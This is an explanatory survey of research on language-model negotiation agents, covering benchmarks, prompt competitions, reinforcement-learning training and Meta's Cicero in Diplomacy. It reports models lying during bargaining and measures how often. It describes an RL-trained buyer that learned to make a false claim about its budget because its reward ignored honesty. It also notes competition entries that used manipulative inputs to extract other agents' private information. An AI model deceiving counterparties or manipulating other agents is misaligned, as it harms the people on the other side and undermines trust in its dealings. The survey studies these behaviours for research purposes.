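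The other comparison did assign roles at random. Students who had been coached on this kind of negotiation bargained over a job offer with seven issues against GPT-5 with its scaffold. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students took 53.8 percent of the surplus. The difference was not significant, and the plausible range for their average share runs from 44.5 to 62.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues rightly take this only as evidence against a medium or large difference. GPT-5 roughly matched people with a semester of training, but it could have been slightly better or slightly worse than they were at such negotiations.

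#### Lies

The researchers also counted lies. GPT-5 judged each transcript with access to both sides' private instructions but not to the identities of the models. A statement counted as a lie if the speaker presented it as fact and it misstated the speaker's own position (by claiming a nonexistent alternative offer, for example), misstated a rule of the exercise, or invented something useful, such as a boss who had refused. Opinions, arithmetic mistakes and vague remarks such as "budget is tight" did not count.

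The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages, and one message can contain several lies. Without scaffolds, the rate was about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 percent for Grok 4. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 percent with several issues to 50 percent with price alone, and o4-mini's rose from 6 to 47 percent. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 48 to 24 percent.

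Identifying lies is partly a matter of opinion. When eight models judged the same transcripts, their agreement on lies was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts came closest to those of two human annotators on 96 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.755. The two annotators' counts correlated with each other at 0.64. GPT-5's counts can support a difference as large as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but hardly one as small as 34 versus 32 percent.

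Lying was associated with slightly better results. In the exercises with several issues, one additional lie per message was associated with 3.2 more percentage points of the surplus. GPT-5.2 told about 0.23 more lies per message than Grok 4, which would correspond to less than one percentage point.

### An opponent with known limits

PieArena can correct for which models faced each other, but it can't show why a model got a poor price. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the second model with a program whose rules and private information they knew. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the two sides negotiate a single price over up to ten rounds.

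The program starts each negotiation by drawing three hidden facts about itself: its reservation value, its urgency and its stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed rules with some randomness then decide when it accepts, what it offers and when it leaves. A language model only puts these decisions into words. A simulated seller that last asked p and has a reservation value of r will next ask roughly

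p − λ(p − r),

plus a little noise. If it asked $100, would take $60 and has a λ of 0.25, its next price is about $90. Urgency raises λ, and a large recent concession by the agent lowers it, so the opponent takes advantage of agents that give way quickly.

Each of 13 models faced the same 1,800 negotiations, 1,200 of which had a zone of possible agreement. The main score for these is surplus efficiency, the average share of the available surplus that the agent wins, with a failed negotiation counting as zero. It splits exactly into two factors:

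surplus efficiency = deal rate × average share of the surplus per deal.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a deal in 99.3 percent of the feasible cases and took 69.9 percent of the surplus in those deals. The product of the two is 0.694. The researchers also ran simple programs that concede a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The table includes the best of these, which concedes 30 percent, and a selection of the models.

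| Agent | Deal rate (%) | Share per deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2 | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1 | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Fixed 30% concession | 99.9 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
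| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 0.363 | 0.189 |

The newer models reach deals at similar rates, and ByteDance's Doubao, which has the highest rate, keeps one of the lowest shares of the surplus. On a bicycle sale with a $30 surplus, Claude Opus 4.6 would keep about $21 per deal and Doubao just under $16. GPT-4o-mini missed almost half the possible deals and did worse than a one-line rule. The 2025 competition between written instructions ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, so its findings about good tactics come from a model that bargains poorly.

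#### Walking away

In the remaining 600 negotiations, no price suited both sides. Nearly every model avoided making a deal in all of them, and the only exception, Qwen3.6-Plus, made about one bad deal. This test is easier than it sounds because the simulated opponent never goes past its own limit, so a deal can close only if the agent breaks its limit. An agent that haggles until the tenth round also passes just as well as one that recognises the problem and leaves. Zhang and colleagues therefore also record whether the agent itself ended the talks, and the models differ widely on this measure. GLM-5.1, one of the best at winning surplus, sometimes offered prices beyond its own limit when no deal was possible.

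#### Where the surplus goes

Because the researchers know the opponent's secrets, they can replay a negotiation and give the agent more information. In the first replay, it also receives the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden facts. In the second, it learns the facts themselves. Write U_base, U_post and U_reveal for the agent's average gain in the ordinary run and the two replays, and U* for the gain of a reference strategy that the researchers computed for this opponent. The gap between the agent and the reference then has three parts:

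U* − U_base = (U_post − U_base) + (U_reveal − U_post) + (U* − U_reveal).

An agent's loss in bargaining can be divided into three parts. The first comes from poor inference, when the agent draws the wrong conclusions from what it sees. The second comes from uncertainty that would remain even with perfect inference. The third is a loss of control, when the agent knows everything it needs and still plays badly.

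For GPT-4o-mini, control accounted for 98 percent of the gap. Even with information about what the seller would accept, it could fail to get that price. For Claude Opus 4.6, inference made up 18 percent, uncertainty 53 and control 29. For Claude Opus 4.7, inference made up 1 percent and uncertainty 130. The uncertainty share exceeded 100 percent because Opus 4.7 did better than the reference strategy once it had the facts, which made its control loss negative. It could do better because the reference strategy works from probabilities and a coarse grid of cases, while the informed agent has the actual facts.

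An agent's uncertainty about the other side's limit isn't really a mistake, since nobody in a real negotiation learns that limit for certain. For a model like Opus 4.7, better reasoning about the opponent would recover little of what is lost to this uncertainty. Information from outside the conversation, such as what a supplier has charged other customers, would probably help most.

The opponent's language also affected the results. Four of the six opponent types form two pairs. Both opponents in a pair follow the same price rules, but one sends messages that reveal its stance and the other sends noncommittal ones. All 13 models won less surplus from the opponents that revealed their stance, although this information should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for four models it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues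 suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much. They also asked the agents in every round what they believed about the opponent, and the leading models' beliefs became no more accurate as the talks went on.

To measure the differences in dollars, the researchers attached resale values and costs to 192 purchases. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed-concession program, and missed 29 percent of the available profit. GPT-4o-mini missed 80 percent. It walked away from two thirds of the negotiations, yet a third of the deals it made lost money.

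### From benchmarks to real negotiations

A model's bargaining score against one opponent may not predict its score against another. GPT-5.4 won just over half the surplus from the simulated opponent in TERMS-Bench, but in Microsoft's purchasing test, the seller took nearly all of it. The tests differ in their instructions and in how the seller behaves, among other things, so either score alone would be misleading about how well GPT-5.4 bargains.

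In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated shop for a year and buy from six types of supplier. Average scores varied much more between the 18 models (by 0.204) than between types of supplier (0.051), so a strong model is usually strong against all of them. But a model's rank could move by as many as 13 places from one type of supplier to another. An average over several types of opponent can identify strong and weak models, but small differences in average rank mean little to someone whose suppliers all behave alike.

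Changing the goods matters less. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on 11 models using Amazon price histories for 831 products, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the old one. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on invented prices. However, the opponent was still the same program, and its designers chose its rules from the research literature rather than fitting them to recordings of real buyers and sellers.

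Both benchmarks also tell the agent what its principal wants. In PieArena's job offer, every start date and benefit has a value the agent can look up. Even then, some models could not add up the values reliably. GPT-4.1 calculated its own result correctly in only 5 percent of the final agreements, while GPT-5.2 was right every time. Real principals seldom provide such numbers, and the agents in Anthropic's book swap learned their principals' preferences only from a short chat. Benchmark scores measure how well an agent bargains when fully briefed, and its results for a real principal will be worse the less complete the briefing is.

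Other features of real negotiations are also missing. PieArena has only two parties. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark of simplified trade talks, describes its scope as bounded and non-predictive. *Cattle Trade*, which builds on a card game, combines auctions, hidden information and bluffing over 50 to 60 turns. That is long enough to test planning, but the players have no real business at stake.

The most serious gap is probably that these exercises leave out future dealings, which can reverse what counts as good bargaining. A supplier who feels cheated, for example, may be slow to help when stock runs short. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each negotiator's suitability for repeat business, on qualities such as honesty and fair dealing. Negotiators with better ratings than their opponents tended to win slightly less of the surplus. That looks like a weakness in a single exercise, but it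 might be worthwhile over ten years of contracts. The exercise can't test this because it ends with one deal, and the rating is only a model's opinion of how a partner would feel.

Two benchmarks partly test repeated dealing. In one version of TERMS-Bench, an agent starts with $100 and buys from a fixed group of suppliers for 50 periods while paying running costs. Five of the seven models tested finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 finished with $110, and GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 after going bankrupt in half its sessions. Each model played only four sessions, so the exact order is uncertain, but small losses per deal clearly add up. This version tests whether a buyer stays solvent, not whether suppliers come to trust it.

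*E-Commerce Bench* comes closest to simulating a lasting relationship between buyer and supplier. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best over its simulated year, scoring 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 bargained worst, scoring 0.596. Accepting the supplier's first quote every time would score 0.50. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. Experience with a supplier did not lead to better prices. For 16 of the 18 models, buying the same item again from the same honest supplier cost more than it would have if the prices they had already negotiated had come in random order. A human buyer would expect a discount for repeat business, or at least remember last month's price and insist on it.

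These figures come from models released up to the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), from November, rates 39 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, on bargaining and other games. Its Elo ratings, like those in chess, rank the models by their results against each other, but they don't show how much surplus a model leaves behind. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in trade and bargaining experiments that vary what each side knows about the other. People and agents also competed in the GLEE Competition (2026), held in August for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, which offered $6,000 in prizes for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. None of these compares newer models with trained students, as PieArena did with GPT-5.

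A newer model is not always a better bargainer, although it would be reasonable to expect improvement, particularly at arithmetic and at following several issues at once. GPT-5.2 ranked clearly below GPT-5 in PieArena, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Opus 4.6 in TERMS-Bench. A company choosing an agent could therefore test the current candidates on its own goods. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the company supplies a typical price and the historical low and high for each product, along with price bounds for each category, and the candidates bargain with a simulated opponent.

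## Prompts, planning aids and training that change bargaining results

A company can get better deals without switching models by rewriting the agent's instructions, adding a planning step before each message, or training the model further. Instructions are the cheapest of these to change. A large competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues tested their effect by having every agent use GPT-4o-mini, so that only the entrants' text differed. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that the study has grown since its first version to 278 participants, 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations, and has been published in PNAS.

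### Warm and dominant instructions

Entrants practised on the sale of a lamp, and their agents then bargained over a table the entrants had not seen. After receiving feedback, the entrants rewrote their agents' instructions for the final round, which included a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer. The tenancy and the job offer each had several issues to negotiate.

GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and on dominance (being firm and pressing one's own needs). An agent can be high on both. The researchers then fitted

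Y = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error,

where Y is a result such as the points an agent won. Here β₁ gives the difference that goes with extra warmth among equally dominant agents.

Over all negotiations, including failed ones, warm agents won more points than cold ones, but only because fewer of their talks failed. In the exercises with several issues, they won fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents won more per deal but reached fewer deals. As a hypothetical example, a warm agent that closes 80 of 100 negotiations at 45 points each would earn 3,600 points, while a dominant one that closes 60 at 55 points each would earn 3,300. In the chair sale, however, dominant agents claimed more value even with failed talks included.

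One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. Another, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

A negotiator can be warm without making concessions. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 price negotiations between five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of the five buyers and had the lowest deal rate (86 percent) and the smallest share of the surplus (24 percent). As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost and then lowered its price quickly. It closed 96 percent of the feasible deals and kept 77 percent of the surplus.

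There are two reasons to be cautious about the result on warmth. First, the entrants chose their own instructions, and people who write warm instructions may also write instructions that are better in other ways. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes controlled experiments in which researchers set the agents' personalities, which would help to settle this. Second, the choice of model matters. Newer models miss far fewer feasible deals than GPT-4o-mini, so if warmth works mainly by preventing failed talks, an agent on a newer model would gain much less from it and could still get a smaller share of each deal.

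The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation. Its instructions had the agent reason step by step before bargaining about

- its role and its objectives, in order of priority;
- how much each issue was worth;
- the range of acceptable prices and the point at which to walk away;
- what the other side probably wanted;
- which of several strategies suited the situation.

NegoMate was also told to keep this analysis from its opponent. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Negotiation teachers have recommended this kind of preparation for decades, but few people would do it before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Because NegoMate used the whole routine every time, we can't tell from the competition which part helped most. Some other entrants used manipulative inputs to make opposing agents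 reveal private information. This could win a great deal of value but left those opponents very dissatisfied.

### Knowing what the other side wants

NegoMate's preparation included working out the other side's priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent gains when it is given those priorities. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each side had private weights for the terms, and its score for a deal was the weighted sum, rescaled so that 0 was as good as walking away and 1 was its ideal deal. In some conditions an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

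| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

The seller did worse when it knew what the buyer wanted. The table's scores cover only completed deals, so they understate the loss. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the informed seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31. The buyer's average stays at about 0.56 because the extra failures offset the better terms it gets in completed deals.

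The models had understood the information. The researchers read their private reasoning and found that informed buyers had identified most of the seller's main priorities correctly by the middle of the talks, with informed sellers somewhat slower. To find out where the advantage went, they measured two things each time an agent changed its offer. The concession is

c = Σ max(0, d_f Δ_f),

where Δ_f is the change in term f, and d_f is +1 or −1 depending on which way the agent believes the other side wants that term to move. The agent's own gain is

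g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ_k) Δ_k,

taken over the K terms with the largest weights θ_k in its own score. A seller who offers a luxury interior because the buyer wants it, and raises the price in return, should have a positive c and a positive g.

When an agent conceded something, g was usually close to zero or negative. Sellers gave buyers the interior or model they wanted and got nothing in return. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from the price when the buyer gave way instead. The first price anyone named was the best predictor of the final price, much better than how much either side cared about price.

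In a further experiment, both agents had to plan a trade before each offer by stating a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and the resulting package. When both sides were informed, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals came no closer to the best ones available. A package could be sensible on its own and still clash with the other side's reply. Planning aids can still help, as PieArena's scaffold did for some models. But they probably need to account for how the other side will respond, as the simulated conversations of Lewis and colleagues did in 2017 and Cicero's planning program did in Diplomacy.

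Cosentino and colleagues found the same gap with DeepSeek-R1, but the gap may not extend to every model. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 did much better when given its opponent's hidden facts. Those facts included the opponent's price limit, though, which is easier to use than a list of priorities across ten terms.

### Training with a checkable reward

Unlike instructions, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model tries a task many times, and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. This works best when a program can check success, as it can with a mathematics answer. A price negotiation can be set up so that a program can check its result too.

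As in PieArena, the setup has to keep binding offers apart from the conversation, because a program can't calculate a reward unless it can distinguish an offer of $50 from a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore give the agent separate commands for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. The agent can argue however it likes in its messages, but only a formal acceptance closes the deal.

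Training then repeats a short cycle. The model negotiates the same case several times, and a program calculates the reward R for each attempt. It converts each reward into an advantage,

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to write the rest. If four attempts earn 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.3 and the advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Comparing attempts at the same case means that the model gets no credit for an easy one.

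#### A buyer that learned to open low

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applied this to Qwen3-30B as a buyer, with 802 Amazon products for training and 128 others for testing. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and a program stopped it from selling below cost. For a buyer with limit B who pays P to a seller with cost C, the reward is

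R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

In the earlier bicycle sale, where the buyer's limit is $70 and the seller's is $40, the buyer earns a reward of 0.5 at a price of $55 and 0.83 at $45. If the buyer's limit is $35 and it pays $40, the reward is −1. Failed talks earn 0, so the buyer does better to walk away than to pay more than its limit. Any offer above the buyer's limit also ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

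The untrained buyer tended to open close to its limit. During the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and by about round 20 it was opening so low that many sellers left. It then raised its openings a little and closed more deals again. After round 30 its openings fell again, but this time it kept the seller talking longer and still closed about 90 percent of the feasible deals.

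Training raised the buyer's average reward on the test products from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 in the same role. The buyer went over its limit in 0.1 percent of cases, down from 10 percent. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, which it had not faced in training, the trained buyer earned 0.41, while a GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.18. Both earned about half of what they had earned from the training seller, which suggests that the training seller was an easy opponent. The trained buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 against sellers who begged, insulted it or refused to concede.

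It got better prices partly by risking the deal. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, it closed 75 percent of the feasible deals, while the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 percent. For a company that needs a part to keep a factory running, the extra failed deals could cost more than the better prices save.

#### Imitation followed by reinforcement

Bergemann and colleagues got a much less impressive result from a longer procedure. They took two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and first trained them to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then applied reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, with the model playing buyer or seller at random. The reward was

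R = 0.5 × (valid format) + 0.5 × (commands that ran) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + (share of the surplus).

Imitation made the models hold out for more. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share per deal as a buyer rose from 22 to 41 percent after imitation, then fell to 20 percent after reinforcement learning. The larger model as a seller closed 97 percent of feasible deals before training, 49 percent after imitation and 99 percent after reinforcement learning. After both stages, most measures were within 2 percentage points of their starting values.

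Both the gain from imitation and the later loss from reinforcement learning carried over to bargaining against o3-mini, which neither stage had used. The smaller buyer's share rose from 11 to 36 percent after imitation, then fell to 12 percent after reinforcement learning.

The researchers blame the reward, and they are clearly right about one failure, which is agreeing to deals at a loss. Such a deal earns no surplus, but neither does walking away, so the reward doesn't discourage it. When no price suited both sides, the smaller model, acting as the seller, still agreed to one in 4 percent of cases before training and in 0.25 percent after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 6.5 percent against o3-mini. The reward in the Amazon experiment avoids this problem by penalizing such deals.

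The falling share per deal needs a different explanation, because a higher share did earn a higher reward. For the larger model as a seller, the fall was partly a sensible correction. After imitation, it reached a deal in 49 percent of negotiations and its share was at most 68 percent in any price range, so it averaged no more than about 0.34 per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it reached a deal in 99 percent of negotiations at a share of 40 percent, for an average of 0.40. Reinforcement learning therefore raised this seller's average, but not much beyond its starting point of about 0.38.

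The two experiments differ in the size of the models, the strength of the opponent, the reward and the use of imitation, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. They do show that training with a checkable reward can produce a strong bargainer, but doesn't always.

### Training towards what people prefer

Both rewards treat a good negotiation as a cheap one, or an expensive one for a seller. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked people what they thought. They built AgoraBench, a set of nine market settings that include monopolies, payment by instalments, sellers with a bad reputation and a choice between several products. They then showed 180 people pairs of negotiations between models and asked which was better. From these choices they derived a score for buyers:

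MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR.

CS is the buyer's share of the surplus. NP (negotiation power) is the drop from the seller's first price, as a fraction of the largest possible drop. AR (acquisition ratio) measures how closely the purchase resembles what the buyer wanted, using a model that compares product descriptions.

Suppose the bicycle seller opens at $90. Buying the right bicycle for $55 gives a CS of 0.5, an NP of 0.7 and an AR of 1, for a total of 2.23. A different bicycle for $52, with the same seller's cost and an AR of 0.8, scores 2.16, so the buyer should not take it even though it is $3 cheaper. MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit did, with an accuracy measure of 0.80 against 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5.

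Oh and colleagues put the MERIT score into the agent's instructions, so that the agent estimated the seller's cost and calculated how good a possible price would be. Across six newer models bargaining with DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the average score from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product and from 1.54 to 1.79 with several. The instructions didn't always beat a much simpler method, in which a program raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from half its budget to all of it. With one product, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher with the simple method (1.86) than with the MERIT instructions (1.78), although a third of its talks failed.

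The researchers also trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to imitate the negotiations that people had preferred. When it could choose between several products, its deal rate rose from 65 to 93 percent and its score from 0.99 to 1.46. With a single product it hardly improved. The training examples came from only one kind of market, but the test covered all nine and used a seller that was not in its training examples, so the gain with several products carried over to new conditions.

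Some of this improvement is circular, because an agent given a formula should score better on it, but prices and profits also improved. A more serious problem is that NP depends on the seller's first price. If the bicycle seller had opened at $140 instead of $90, the same purchase at $55 would have had an NP of 0.85 instead of 0.7, although the buyer would be no better off. People do enjoy a large discount, so MERIT may well describe their preferences accurately, but an inflated opening price is not a good reason for an agent to rate a deal more highly.

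### What the reward leaves out

MERIT takes into account the choice of product as well as the price, but like the other rewards, it has no term for honesty. In the Amazon experiment, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product with a list price of $70. It opened at $10 and later succeeded with the false claim that it could go no higher than $30. The reward depends on the final price and on keeping to the rules, so if a false statement lowers the price, training will tend to make such statements more common, even if nobody instructs the model to lie. Competitive pressure can encourage deception in models as it does in people.

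A reward can include more than surplus. Huang and colleagues trained models with a penalty for leaking secrets, and a developer could similarly subtract something for each false claim:

R′ = R − λ × (number of false claims),

where λ sets how much surplus a lie must gain before it pays. A program knows the buyer's true budget, so it can check a claim about it. But something must first recognise the claim in ordinary language, and the models that judged PieArena's transcripts often disagreed about what was a lie. If λ is small, the agent may also learn that some lies are worth the price.

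The relationship between the parties is harder to include in the reward, because each training case, like most of the benchmark exercises, ends with one deal. One option is to reward the agent over a series of deals with a seller that adapts. Another is to ask the other side how satisfied it was, as Vaccaro and colleagues did in their competition. Models gave those satisfaction ratings, which had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings. That is useful for comparing hundreds of agents, but it leaves considerable room for an agent to satisfy the model and not the supplier.

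## Diplomacy-playing systems

In the board game Diplomacy, the same seven players negotiate turn after turn, unlike in most of the exercises so far. A player who breaks a promise in spring may need the victim's help in autumn. Researchers have used the game for decades to study programs that negotiate. In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first program to play it at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English.

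Each player runs one of the powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A power starts with three or four centres and can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it controls. A player who gets 18 centres wins outright.

In every spring and autumn turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so one unit attacking another fails. If a second unit supports the attack, it succeeds two against one, and the defender must retreat or disband. The supporting unit can belong to a different player, and much of the negotiation is about getting this support.

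The rules of Diplomacy don't enforce agreements. Players' messages are cheap talk, meaning that they carry no penalty to send and bind nobody. If a player expects support and gets attacked instead, she can only complain to the others and look for revenge. Deals also create value in a narrower sense than in a job negotiation, because once the players have taken the unoccupied supply centres, anything two of them gain together comes from another player.

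### How Cicero chooses its moves and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which has a planning program that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The planning program picks an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, and the language model turns the intent into a message.

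The language model is small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters. It learned first from general internet text, then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games. Those messages came with no record of what their writers were planning. The orders a writer eventually played are a poor guide, because the writer may have lied or changed plans later. The researchers therefore trained another model to read a conversation and infer which orders the two players seemed to be agreeing on.

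In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain how they kept lies from skewing this second model. They used a language model to estimate how likely the other player was to open the next turn with something like "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5 percent of turns that looked most dishonest. As a result, a lie in the data tends to be labeled with the action it appears to promise. If someone wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked, the label is still likely to be support into Belgium. The language model learns to write that sentence when the plan is to give support, and during play the plan comes from Cicero's planner.

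#### Predicting the other players

To plan, Cicero has to guess what six other people will do. A model trained to imitate human players gives a probability τ_i(a) that player i will choose the orders a, given the board and the conversation. Imitation alone is unreliable, however, since it can pick up accidental links between words and moves. Cicero therefore assumes that each player wants a good result but stays fairly close to what people usually do. Player i chooses a strategy π_i to maximise

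U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the player's expected score given the other players' strategies π_−i, D measures how far the strategy departs from the imitation model's prediction, and λ sets how much that departure costs. If Q(a) is the expected score from the orders a, the resulting probability of a is proportional to

τ_i(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose Italy has just promised Austria its support. The imitation model gives an 80 percent chance that Italy keeps its word and a 20 percent chance that it attacks, but attacking would raise Italy's expected score by 0.05, where an outright win is worth 1. With λ at 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 22 percent. With λ at 0.05 it rises to 40 percent, and with λ at 0.01 to 97 percent. Cicero uses a range of values for λ because some players stick to habit more than others.

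To predict whether Italy will keep a promise, Cicero therefore estimates what people usually do after such a message and whether Italy would gain by breaking the promise. It does not need a separate lie detector.

#### One message from plan to text

In the paper's illustration, Cicero plays Austria and has asked Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy replies by asking for support into Bulgaria. This changes the imitation model's predictions for both players, so Cicero predicts everyone's moves again and chooses its orders. Its army in Vienna will move to Bohemia, and its army in Serbia will support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.

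The intent must also include orders for Italy. From the orders that Italy might plausibly play, Cicero picks the one that is best for Austria, which is for Italy's unit in Tyrolia to support the move into Bohemia. The language model receives both sets of orders along with the board and the conversation. It writes "Sure thing!" and adds that it has ordered Serbia to support Greece into Bulgaria.

Before sending a draft, Cicero runs it through several filters. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, such as a wrong place name, and rejected 53 percent of drafts in tournament games. Another filter drops any message that would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely to a reader, since such a message probably contradicts the plan.

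Messages that match Cicero's plan too closely may also warn a victim of an attack. When the stakes are high enough, it drafts eight messages, estimates how the recipient would respond to each, and discards the three with the worst expected results for itself.

### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game. Its average score was 25.8 percent, more than double its 82 opponents' average of 12.4 percent, and it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

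The games stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of their number of centres. A player with 12 centres, facing opponents with 8, 6, 4 and 4, would score 144/276, or 52 percent. The average score across the seven players is always one seventh, about 14 percent.

The opponents didn't know that one of the players was a program. The researchers withheld this because, in earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. During the games, no one sent a message suggesting that they had noticed.

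Two expert players from the team also judged unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations, without knowing which version of the model had written each one.

| What the language model received | Consistent with the board (%) | Consistent with the plan (%) | High quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62 | 76 | 21 |
| Conversation and board | 84 | 83 | 29 |
| Conversation, board and intents | 87 | 93 | 37 |

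The share of Cicero's messages that were consistent with its plan rose from 76 to 93 percent, with 7 points coming from giving the language model the board state and 10 from giving it the intents. These figures show that the planner could control what the language model wrote, but not that the messages helped Cicero win.

#### Games without useful messages

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) tested how much Cicero's messages helped. The researchers ran 180 games, each between seven copies of Cicero, of which three could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three could write freely. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through. In the rest, the researchers replaced every message with a random one from an old game.

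The best of these conditions, which allowed only messages about game actions, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 0.9. For a copy of Cicero, playing France instead of Russia, a power of middling strength, added 2.8 centres, or about 14 times as much.

This is good evidence that Cicero's strength is mainly tactical, but it comes from games without human players. Copies of Cicero share a planner, so they can probably predict each other fairly well without messages, whereas a person might well attack a neighbour who never writes or who writes nonsense. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also reports that Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, observed that it had learned to exploit features of the communication phase. On the other hand, Meta's Diplodocus reached a very high level in a version of the game without messages.

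#### Games with people who expected a program

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people, after telling them that they would face a program. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 games. Cicero had 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good, but it was still clearly stronger. As Austria, Cicero finished with 7.9 centres on average and people with 1.0, though the averages for Italy were nearly equal, at 4.1 and 3.9.

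To compare the players' honesty, the researchers measured broken commitments. A broken commitment is a stated promise to act that the later action contradicts, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive. They trained a program to turn English messages into lists of moves, and asked people to enter their planned moves before talking. (For Cicero, they could read the plan directly.) Write I_j for the orders player j planned before the talks and F_j for the orders j finally submitted. Then

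- j breaks a commitment if j promises a move a, and a is not in F_j;
- i persuades j if i suggests a move a that is not in I_j but is in F_j.

People and Cicero tried to persuade at about the same rate, in roughly 8 percent of their messages. Their results differed.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment (%) | Persuasion attempts that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5 | 21.1 |
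| Person to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Cicero to person | 0.8 | 10.9 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6 | 7.0 |

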